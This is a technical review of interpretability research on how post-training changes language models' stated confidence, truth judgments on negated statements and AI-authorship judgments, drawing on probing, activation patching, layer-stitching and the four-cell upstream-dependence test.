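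*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also reports a compact core for stated confidence, in the middle and late layers of instruction-tuned models, but describes it as insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Gemma's ratings did partly separate right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.71). Both results can be true if a model forms a reasonable assessment and later layers raise the rating. The paper suggests that post-training may strengthen this bias, and proposes comparing base, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints next.

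### Decodable correctness and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how a model's confidence rating relates to what a probe can decode about its chance of being right. They prompted the base version of Qwen2.5 7B in two ways. In the first, they asked it to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. In the second, they asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem and told it not to try.

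They trained a linear probe on the first kind to predict how often the model would solve each problem in 50 attempts, and a probe on the second to predict the rating. The probes explained 55% and 85% of the variation in new examples, respectively. But the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

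A single pair of directions could miss a relationship that involves several dimensions. The researchers therefore extracted ten directions for each property and compared the two sets, which were about as far apart as random sets of the same size. Removing the ten directions for correctness from the internal states left the rating probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing the ten directions for the rating left the correctness probe with 72% to 96% of its own. So these probes separate the two properties, though not completely.

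The measured similarity between the two directions depends on the method, however. When Miao and Ungar used differences of class means instead of trained probes, it reached 0.26 in layer 21. A trained probe may tilt away from a correlated feature, as Marks and Tegmark showed for truth, and this may explain some of the apparent independence.

The relationship also changed with the task. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity between the class-mean directions fell to −0.63 in layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the internal states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the request itself.

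Gemma rated an answer that was already in the prompt, while Qwen had to predict its success on a problem it had not yet solved. Qwen's task therefore has no counterpart to Gemma's newline state. This difference may explain why the Qwen result seems to contradict the results for Gemma, whose ratings do reflect something about the answer.

Mixing up the kinds of confidence can also make training look more effective than it is. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to predict their own accuracy raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. The paper notes that the first figure is for stated ratings and the second for a linear probe. Since a probe could already predict the accuracy of Qwen's base model well, part of the improvement may come from switching to a probe rather than from the fine-tuning.

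### Which studies compare models before and after post-training

Miao and Ungar found this orthogonality in a base model, so post-training did not create it, at least in Qwen2.5 7B. They also computed steering vectors for stated confidence in three base models and applied them to the corresponding instruct models. The table gives the average stated confidence in percent. A strength of 0.75 means the added vector is three quarters as long as a typical internal state.

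| Instruct model | Strength −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 80.5 | 90.2 |

The base model's direction still works after post-training, as expected under the second view. But in Qwen and Llama, the smaller negative push lowered the rating by only 2 points, and large drops required a very strong push. The experiment also lacks a comparison with each instruct model's own direction, which would show how much of the effect post-training preserved.

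Miao and Ungar obtained a wide range of ratings by adding notes to the prompt, such as an instruction to stay below 30 for most problems, so the resulting vectors may partly encode the instruction to write a low or high number. The ratings also vary between experiments without steering. Base Llama's average rating on MMLU is 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in another. It is therefore hard to tell how far post-training raised stated confidence in these models.

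Most of the other internal studies contain no such comparison.

| Study | Kind of confidence | Comparison of base and post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Token probability | Overlap of entropy neurons, by weights only |
| Joshi and colleagues | Token probability | None |
| Miao and colleagues | Token probability and decodable correctness | None, only instruct and chat models |
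| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | Stated confidence | None |
| *Wired for Overconfidence* | Stated confidence | None, only instruction-tuned models |
| Miao and Ungar | Decodable correctness and stated confidence | Base directions steer instruct models |

The third view therefore rests largely on an inference. Post-training changes confidence, and confidence depends on several layers, so post-training presumably changes it in several layers. But changing just one layer can change the result of a process that runs through fifteen. If post-training altered only how Gemma forms its assessment at the newline, the later steps would produce a different rating even though their weights were the same. The behavioural comparisons show that DPO makes a model overconfident, but not where in the model the change occurs.

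A small change to the swap experiment would test this. Researchers could insert the newline state from an SFT checkpoint into the DPO checkpoint on the same question and answer, and measure how much of the difference in ratings disappears. If most of the difference disappears when the state is swapped at layer 25, post-training has changed how the model assesses its answer. If little of it disappears at any layer, the change lies in how later layers turn the assessment into a rating, or in the other routes that carry the assessment.

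## Does the layer where truth can be decoded decide the answer?

A probe may decode a statement's truth from a layer even if the model's answer doesn't depend on that information. This matters for all three views because much of their evidence concerns where a property can be decoded. Laubrock compared probes with answers in six base models and their post-trained versions: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B, Qwen3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Post-training improved answers to one kind of question and worsened answers to another, although probes could decode the relevant property both before and after.

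### Sensitivity and bias

A model that always answers "False" is right half the time on a balanced test, but it may still distinguish true statements from false ones. For example, it might give "False" a probability of 99% for false statements and 80% for true ones. To detect this, Laubrock scores each statement by the log-odds of "True" against "False" and computes the AUROC, here the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The sensitivity d′ is then

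d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the scores of true and false statements follow normal distributions of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1. A perfect AUROC would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps it at a value that depends on the number of items. For 748 pairs of statements, the cap is 4.54.

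A bias towards one answer adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change their order. Suppose two true statements score −3 and −2, and two false ones score −5 and −4. The model answers "False" to all four, but it scores both true statements above both false ones, so adding 3.5 to every score would make all four answers right. If instead the true statements score −5 and −4 and the false ones −3 and −2, the model still answers "False" four times, but adding 3.5 makes every answer wrong. A bias therefore can't produce a d′ reliably below zero, which requires something that distinguishes true statements from false ones and pushes the answer the wrong way.

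Some gaps in accuracy between probes and answers do come from a bias toward one answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. Its scores still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89 (a d′ of about 1.7), and a probe reached 0.96. Shifting the decision threshold by one constant, chosen on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The base model already answered "YES" almost always, so post-training did not create the bias.

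Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the "hidden knowledge" that probes find is already present in a model's output probabilities. But they also found a failure that changing the threshold cannot fix. When the prompt used arbitrary letters as answers, the AUROC of Qwen3 4B fell to 0.03 (a d′ of about −2.7) with one order of the options.

### Negated statements

Laubrock tested truth judgments on 748 pairs of negated statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The probes read the internal state at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way up the network. The table gives d′ for the probes and for the models' own answers.

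| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, SFT | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The probes were at the cap in every base model, but the answers were not. Base OLMo 2 and base Apertus almost always answered "False", and Apertus also ranked false statements above true ones. SFT corrected both models, and it did more than remove their bias towards "False", because d′ also rose. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 needed no correction, and SFT made OLMo 3 slightly worse. The Gemma base models put about a quarter or less of their probability on the two answer words, so their values are less reliable.

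Post-training improved answers much less for affirmative statements about diverse facts. Base OLMo 2's answers to these had a d′ of 1.79, not far below the probe's 2.15, and the final model's reached 1.84. Laubrock interprets this to mean that post-training helps when a model's answers don't fully reflect what it represents internally, but not when the model lacks the fact.

However, the perfect probe scores show only that the fact is decodable at the last token. Every statement in the negated set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city is not in the country. A probe trained on this set can score perfectly by treating a match between city and country as a sign of falsehood, even if the internal state records only whether the two match. The scores therefore don't establish Laubrock's conclusion that every model has combined the fact with the negation by the last token.

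A second probe suggests that base OLMo 2 and base Apertus had not combined the negation with whether city and country match, at least not along the direction they use for plain statements. When Laubrock trained this probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones, it tended to rank false statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. It evidently responded to whether city and country match, regardless of the "not". After SFT, a probe trained in the same way tended to rank true negated statements above false ones, with a d′ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus.

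Base Apertus's answers fit this explanation, since the model leaned further towards "True" when city and country matched. Laubrock did not test whether the answers follow the probe statement by statement. If they do, base Apertus used its truth direction consistently, but that direction was wrong for negated statements.

### How the truth direction can be preserved and still change sign

This change of sign is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that a base model's truth direction still works after post-training, because their transfer tests used only affirmative statements.

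In the two-dimensional account of truth, a direction learned from affirmative statements ranks false negated statements above true ones when q, the part that "not" reverses, is longer than the general truth direction g. Suppose that g and q are at right angles and that SFT changes their lengths from 0.8 and 1 to 1.1 and 0.7. The old and new affirmative directions, g + q, have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so a probe for affirmative statements would transfer well between the checkpoints. But g is now longer than q, so the same kind of probe ranks negated statements correctly.

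The negated direction, g − q, also turns only slightly in this example, so a probe trained on negated statements in one checkpoint should work on them in the other. Laubrock found that such probes transferred without loss in the upper layers of OLMo 2.

No one has yet shown both findings in the same model. Du and colleagues studied Llama and Mistral with four worked examples in every prompt, whereas Laubrock found the change of sign in OLMo 2 and Apertus without examples. Measuring the lengths of g and q before and after SFT in all four models would show whether the explanation is right.

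### Where SFT repairs the answers

To find which weights were responsible for the repair, Laubrock combined weights from the base and SFT checkpoints and tested the combined models on 300 pairs of negated statements. With 300 pairs, d′ cannot exceed 4.15. Both models have 32 layers.

In OLMo 2, the base model had a d′ of 0.63 and the SFT model 3.20. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored 3.76, so the improvement didn't depend on SFT's changes to those 8 layers. With the first 16 layers from the base model, the score fell to 0.38.

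The pattern was similar in Apertus, where the base model scored −0.87 and the SFT model 4.15. Replacing the bottom 8 layers of the SFT model with base layers left the score at 4.15, but replacing 12 lowered it to 1.33 and replacing 16 lowered it to −0.94. Replacing the bottom 8 layers of the base model with SFT layers raised its score to 1.21, and replacing 12 raised it to 4.15. The repair therefore depends mainly on the weights of layers 9 to 16, and in Apertus partly on those of lower layers.

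The main comparison used probes on a layer above this range. Truth was perfectly decodable there in both checkpoints, so a map of decodability at the last token would have shown no difference between a model that misjudged the statements and one that judged them well.

#### At which tokens the repair appears

Stitching exchanges the states at every position. To find out which positions matter, Laubrock patched some of them at a time, using 100 pairs. In OLMo 2, the base model's d′ on these pairs was 0.34 and the SFT model's was 3.09. When the base model received the SFT model's states at the tokens of the statement after layer 12, its d′ rose to 2.59. The share of the repair that this patch transferred is

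(2.59 − 0.34) / (3.09 − 0.34) = 2.25 / 2.75 = 82%.

All other positions and all higher layers still came from the base model. The upper layers of base OLMo 2 could therefore process a negated statement correctly once its tokens had the right states. In this model, SFT changed the states that the later layers receive more than it changed how those layers process them.

The shares were smaller for the other models. The table shows the largest share of the repair that the statement's tokens transferred to the base model, and the layer by which the tokens after the statement carried nearly all of it. For the Gemma models, the donor was the final post-trained model.

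| Model | Largest share from the statement | Layer of that share | Later tokens carry nearly all by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% | 12 of 32 | layer 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 12 of 48 | layer 20 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23% | 14 of 32 | layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% | 11 of 34 | layer 20 |

In OLMo 2, the statement's share fell to 33% at layer 16 and to zero from layer 20. By then, the later tokens had already taken in information from the base model's own version of the statement, so replacing the statement's states came too late. The drop therefore doesn't show that the statement had become irrelevant.

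The small share in Gemma 3 4B is also misleading by itself. Putting the post-trained model's statement states into the base model did little, but putting the base model's statement states into the post-trained model at layer 11 reduced its d′ from 3.42 to 0.09. The changed statement states were therefore necessary for the repair but not sufficient, which would be expected if the repair needs changes at several positions together. In Gemma 3 12B, even the states at the instruction and question before the statement accounted for a large part of the repair at layer 16.

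In these prompts the question comes before the statement, so SFT might have changed only how the model reads a statement when it knows the task. Laubrock therefore repeated the patching with the statement first. In OLMo 2, the statement's tokens still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12, although the model had not yet seen any question when it processed them. SFT had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes negated sentences in general.

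The strict version of the second view, that only the readout changes, therefore fails for OLMo 2. It fits Apertus better, where most of the repair first appeared at the tokens after the statement. But lower layers may already have passed information from a changed representation of the statement to those tokens.

### Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text

In Laubrock's other main test, the models had to classify German texts as written by a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Here, a positive d′ means the models' scores leaned more towards "AI" for AI-written texts than for human ones.

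Probes separated the two classes in all six model families (Laubrock counts the two Gemma sizes separately), with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The information is superficial, since classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, but the models still made little use of it in their answers. The table gives d′ for each base model and its final version on the same plain prompt.

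| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

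Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Where Laubrock could compare stages, most of the decline came with SFT. These values measure the models' graded preferences rather than their final choices. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

A d′ below zero may mean that the models apply a fixed stereotype of AI writing, not that they detect AI authorship and then report the opposite. Such a stereotype will be right on some texts and wrong on others, because features that mark AI writing in a newspaper article can mark human writing in a chat. A probe trained on newspaper segments in Gemma 3 or Qwen3 ordered the chats the wrong way round. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI-written messages used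 more verbs and adverbs.

#### Reworded prompts

Laubrock repeated the comparison with a paraphrased prompt and with the question placed before the text. Across all three prompts, d′ fell by 0.29 on average and in 39 of 54 comparisons, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined with every prompt. With the question first, the average decline was still 0.30, though two families improved and the family-level test was no longer significant. The decline holds on average, but a result for one model with one prompt is weak evidence.

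#### Early weights and later tokens

Stitching experiments suggested that lower layers matter for authorship than for negation. On the textbook summaries, base Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 and its SFT version had −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored 0.59, so restoring the early layers removed the harm. In OLMo 2, combining the first 6 SFT layers with the base model's later layers was enough to cause the full decline.

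However, the hybrids did not always behave like a mixture of the two models. When the first 8 layers of Apertus came from the SFT model and the rest from the base model, the hybrid scored −0.50, far worse than the SFT model. With only the first layer from the SFT model, it scored 0.73, better than either model. On the chats, restoring early base layers removed most or all of SFT's effect, but putting early SFT layers into the base model did not produce it. The early weights clearly matter, but these results don't show that SFT's effect depends on them alone.

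Patching showed more clearly which positions carried the difference between the checkpoints. From layer 14 onward in both models, the states after the text carried it, and exchanging the text's own states had no effect on the judgments of the summaries. In earlier layers, the text's own states carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

Probes showed the same difference between positions. A probe trained on one checkpoint at the tokens of the text worked almost as well on the other checkpoint. At the last token, the same transfer lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. For authorship, the second view fits fairly well from the middle of the network upwards, although the weights that cause the change are in lower layers.

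#### The effect of a stated base rate

Post-training also changed how the models responded to being told how common AI texts were. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt saying that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. For an ideal observer who takes this share as the prior probability, moving from 20% to 80% raises the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

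This makes the odds 16 times as high. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by 1.21. The largest shift multiplies the odds by about 56,000.

Part of this increase arose because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds to everything. Measured in standard deviations of the scores among texts of the same class, the statement moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 and the post-trained ones by 2.0 to 5.3. The shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 in post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the sentence named the human share first. The safer conclusion is therefore that post-training made the models react more strongly, not that it made them give base rates too much weight in general.

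### Two thousand examples can set the direction of the readout

The training data may explain the opposite effects on negation and authorship. Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2, about 939,000 conversations, and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Post-training may improve a judgment when the data contain valid examples of it and otherwise leave its direction to chance.

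To test whether examples can set the direction, Laubrock fine-tuned base OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgments of German news articles. Depending on the run, the labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal texts come from AI. Other runs left out the judgments or replaced them with questions about the same articles' topics. Each run trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole network. The table gives the average d′ over three runs of each kind.

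| Added examples | New news articles | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic of the article | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correctly labeled examples greatly improved the model's judgments of news, and the improvement carried over to textbook summaries, but judgments of the chats became worse than chance. Probes on the model's activations at the text could recover authorship about equally well before and after this training, so the training had mainly changed how the model used the authorship information it already represented.

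The chats are a stricter test of that explanation. If training on news taught the model to apply the cues of AI-written news everywhere, its answers to individual chats should follow those cues even where they are misleading. Laubrock trained a probe on news in the base model and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with the answers of the models trained on random labels.

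Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences from the news predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. The probe's correlation remained about 0.6 after controlling for either one. The model had therefore learned to use something beyond word frequencies that base OLMo 2 already represented. This is the best evidence in the study for the second view, because the prediction concerns individual texts and the control runs rule out practice with the question as the explanation.

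The experiment shows what training can do, but not what OLMo 2's original SFT did. The run without added judgments left the model close to its base version, whereas the original SFT lowered d′ to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and the summaries. It is not known which part of the original data caused this decline.

### Removing what a probe reads

Comparing checkpoints is one way to test whether a model uses the information a probe can decode. Another is to remove that information and see how many answers change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this in Gemma 2 9B Instruct with a truth probe based on the two-dimensional account. When the model was prompted to answer deceptively, the probe separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98.

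They split the internal state into 16,384 sparse features and ranked them once by how closely each feature's direction matches the probe's, and once by how strongly a small change in the feature shifts the model's score for "True" against "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed sets of 16 features, or the whole truth direction, and counted how many answers changed.

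| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18% |
| 16 features chosen by their contribution to the probe's output | 18% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | about 1% |

The features closest to the probe's direction had little effect on the answers, although removing them changed the probe's own output more than removing the features high in both rankings did. A feature can align with the probe's direction but rarely be active. The probe was useful for finding features that affect the answers when features were chosen by their actual contribution to its output, which also reflects how active they are. This worked almost three times as well as choosing them by direction alone.

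Removing the whole direction left over 80% of the answers unchanged. Either the model computes most answers without using this direction, or later layers can recover the information from elsewhere. Removing a larger set of 54 features drawn from both rankings changed 27% of answers, so these features must affect the answer through more than the truth direction. The experiment covers one layer of one post-trained model, so it can't show whether post-training changed any of this.

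Decodability and influence can also differ for properties other than truth. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the states at the objects' positions affected the model's answer, although probes could hardly decode the count there. In the final layers, probes decoded the count well at the same positions, but changing the states no longer affected the answer, apparently because the model had already passed the information on.

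*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B that detect a concept correctly but suppress it, instead of strengthening it, when added to the internal state. Deciding in advance when to flip a direction's sign improved a common steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that falsehood was easiest to decode about a third of the way up Minerva 7B, but an intervention to bring out the suppressed truth changed only three of the model's outputs.

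Successful interventions also have limits as evidence. Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit to each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads, one head at a time. For five of these heads, editing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model for truthfulness, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found a similar gap without using probes. It used patching to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, and then edited them at various layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger patching effects (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%. Patching and editing need not agree, because patching shows which states carry a fact in a particular run,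 while editing shows which weights can override it.

### Experiments that would settle the question

The answer varies between models, but a few experiments could settle it for a given model. For negation, researchers should train probes on plain and negated statements together, so that a probe can't succeed just by checking whether the city and country match. If such a probe succeeds at the last token of base Apertus while the model still answers wrongly, the base model has combined the fact with "not" but fails to use the result. If the probe fails on the base model and succeeds only after SFT, then SFT taught the model to combine them.

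Researchers could then remove the direction this probe finds at each layer, or swap the activations along it between true and false statements, and measure the change in d′. Counting changed answers is not enough, because a shift in bias also changes answers. Running these tests at the statement and at the last token, with random directions as a control, would show whether the layers where the probe scores best are also the ones the answer depends on.

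Laubrock mentions, but did not run, an experiment that could locate the change made by SFT. It would replace the statement's states at every layer up to a given depth, not just at one layer, so that up to that depth the recipient's later tokens could attend only to the donor's version of the statement. If this transferred the whole repair in Apertus, SFT would have changed how the model encodes the statement. If it transferred little, the change would be in the processing at the later tokens.

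## Does a late-layer change work without the earlier layers trained with it?

If replacing the upper layers of a post-trained model with those of its base model removes a new behaviour, the behaviour depends on the post-trained upper layers. Those layers might produce it from any state the base model supplies, or only from states that the post-trained lower layers have prepared. Zhou designed a test that distinguishes these cases and applied it to released models and to a controlled training experiment.

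### The four-cell test

The test takes a base model B and a descendant D, which is a model that someone trained further from B. It cuts both at the same layer. U stands for the internal states that enter the cut from the layers below ("upstream"), and L for the layers above it. Zhou runs all four combinations of U_B or U_D with L_B or L_D and gives each the score

Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻).

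Zhou chooses the two tokens by having both models continue the same prompt, each always picking its most likely token, until they first disagree. The descendant's token at that point is t⁺, and the base model's is t⁻.

Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's has one effect after the base model's state and another after the descendant's own state:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

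Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Zhou calls C the upstream-dependence interaction. If C is near zero, the late change works about equally well on either state. If it is positive, the late change works better after the earlier layers trained with it.

In an invented example, the scores are −1.0 for the pure base model, −0.2 for base state with descendant late layers, −0.4 for descendant state with base late layers, and 2.0 for the pure descendant. Then Δ_B is 0.8, Δ_D is 2.4 and C is 1.6. Only the pure descendant scores above zero, so the descendant's token becomes the more likely of the two only when both changes are present.

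The early change has the same interaction with the late one. In the example, the early change adds 0.6 with the base model's late layers and 2.2 with the descendant's, again a difference of 1.6. A positive C is therefore equally good evidence that the early change depends on the late one. A negative C means the two changes overlap, so each adds less once the other is in place.

Zhou replaces the states at every token position, since patching only one position can miss part of the effect. In an example from *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), two sentences differ in two words. A layer-2 patch that covers just one of these words has only around half the effect of a patch that covers every position.

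Some dependence between layers is normal in any deep network. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) measures it within a single model as the part of a later layer's update that appears only when an earlier layer has contributed. C is more specific because it measures whether the changes from further training depend on each other.

### Instruction tuning in five model families

Zhou applied the test to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. The cut was about 60% of the way up each network. Half of the 600 prompts were ordinary conversation, a quarter asked for a particular format, and a quarter concerned safety.

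On average, the instruction-tuned late layers added 0.759 logits to the score after the base model's state and 2.439 after their own model's state. The interaction is

C = 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680,

with a 95% confidence interval from 1.603 to 1.757. The late layers therefore kept about 31% of their effect when they received the base model's state. C was positive in every family, from 1.253 in Llama to 2.534 in Mistral.

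The difference was large enough to affect which token ranked first. When the instruction-tuned model's late layers ran on the base model's state, they changed the most likely token in 49% of cases, but moved the instruction-tuned model's token into first place in only 22%. When they ran on their own model's state, they changed the most likely token in 53% of cases and moved the instruction-tuned model's token into first place in 51%. On base states, then, the late layers often switched to a token that the instruction-tuned model would not have chosen.

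A companion study by the same researcher, *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), suggests that how much a late-layer change depends on the earlier layers varies with what one measures. Zhou used the logit lens and a trained variant of it to measure how far each layer's prediction was from the model's final one. In all six pairs tested, the instruction-tuned model settled on its final prediction at a later layer than the base model.

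Putting an instruction-tuned model's late feed-forward blocks into the base model increased the late distance by 0.34 nats, a unit of difference between probability distributions. Putting the base model's late blocks into the tuned model reduced it by 0.51 nats. On this measure, about two thirds of the late effect appeared without the tuned earlier layers. However, in a check that varied the choice of layers, the increase shrank to 0.07 nats, with an interval that included zero, while the reduction was 0.63 nats.

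### OpenMath2 and other descendants of Llama

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on solutions to mathematics problems. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when given the base model's state and 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own state. The difference, C, was −0.15, with an interval that included zero. This late effect was larger than the average for the instruction-tuned models but did not depend on the earlier layers trained with it, so the size of a late effect does not show whether it depends on earlier changes.

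This may be because the base model's earlier layers already provide what the late layers need for mathematics. Consistent with this, *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* reports that removing a few critical layers lowers math accuracy by up to 80%, and that the same layers remain critical after instruction tuning, distillation or RL.

The test scores one token at the point where the two models first disagree, and that disagreement may be only about wording or notation. This is too narrow to establish Zhou's description of OpenMath2's late layers as containing a learned mathematical capability, or to show that the base model's lower layers could solve mathematics problems with OpenMath2's upper layers. C can also be near zero when the lower layers have changed in useful ways, as long as those changes contribute separately from the upper layers.

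Zhou then compared seven released descendants of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,400 prompts, with the cut at layer 19 of 32. The table also includes two control models, which Zhou made by further training the base model on plain text about code or biomedicine.

| Descendant of Llama 3.1 8B | C in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Control trained on code | −0.002 |
| Control trained on biomedical text | +0.018 |
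| Tülu 3 after SFT | +0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model | +1.391 |
| Meta's Instruct model | +1.570 |
| Hermes 3 | +1.646 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | +1.732 |
| Tülu 3 after RL | +2.202 |

The controls learned from their training, since their prediction loss on new text from their own field fell by almost 5%. So further training doesn't automatically produce a large interaction. But these runs were much smaller than a full post-training pipeline, and small changes limit how large an interaction can be. The result also depends on the prompts, as the biomedical model's C rose to 0.283 on biomedical prompts.

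The rise through the Tülu 3 stages is harder to interpret, partly because each checkpoint disagrees with the base model at different tokens. C also depends on the scale of the logits. If a training stage doubled every logit, C would double too, although the late layers would keep the same share of their effect on base states. Training on preferences and rewards tends to sharpen output distributions, so some of the rise after SFT may come from scale alone. Reporting the ratio Δ_B / Δ_D for each checkpoint would help rule this out.

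Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, combined states and upper layers from the SFT and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and measured how the carry in an addition problem affected the next digit. The interaction between the source of the states and the source of the upper layers was close to zero at layers 27 and 28. This is weak evidence that the two checkpoints encode carries compatibly, because the test used only 15 pairs of problems. In a larger controlled test within each checkpoint, the patches never produced the complete answer expected from changing the carry.

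In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in base Llama 3.1 8B that, when added to DeepSeek-R1-Distill, made it go back and revise its reasoning more often. Adding the same direction to the base model did not have this effect, so the direction's influence on this behaviour depended on weights that fine-tuning changed.

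### The same answers, requested in words or by invented codes

Released models differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, so comparing them can't show what causes a high or low C. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models that differed in only one respect. Each model learned to answer a short problem in one of four forms: plain, in JSON, in XML, or with the characters reversed.

The familiar version used ordinary words to request the form, while the novel version used an invented code such as "DAX". Both versions used the same problems, target answers, number of updates and other training settings. Zhou ran this comparison three times on each of two base models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, training a small set of added weights each time.

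All the models learned the task, using the requested form on at least 99.8% of new problems. Zhou then measured C at the first token of the answer on 468 prompts.

| Base model and run | C, familiar wording | C, invented codes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, run 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, run 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3 4B, run 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
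| Llama 3.1 8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The average shift was +5.56 in Qwen and +4.18 in Llama, and it was positive in every run. The target answers were the same, so they can't explain the difference. The way a prompt requests an answer can therefore change how training divides the work between early and late layers.

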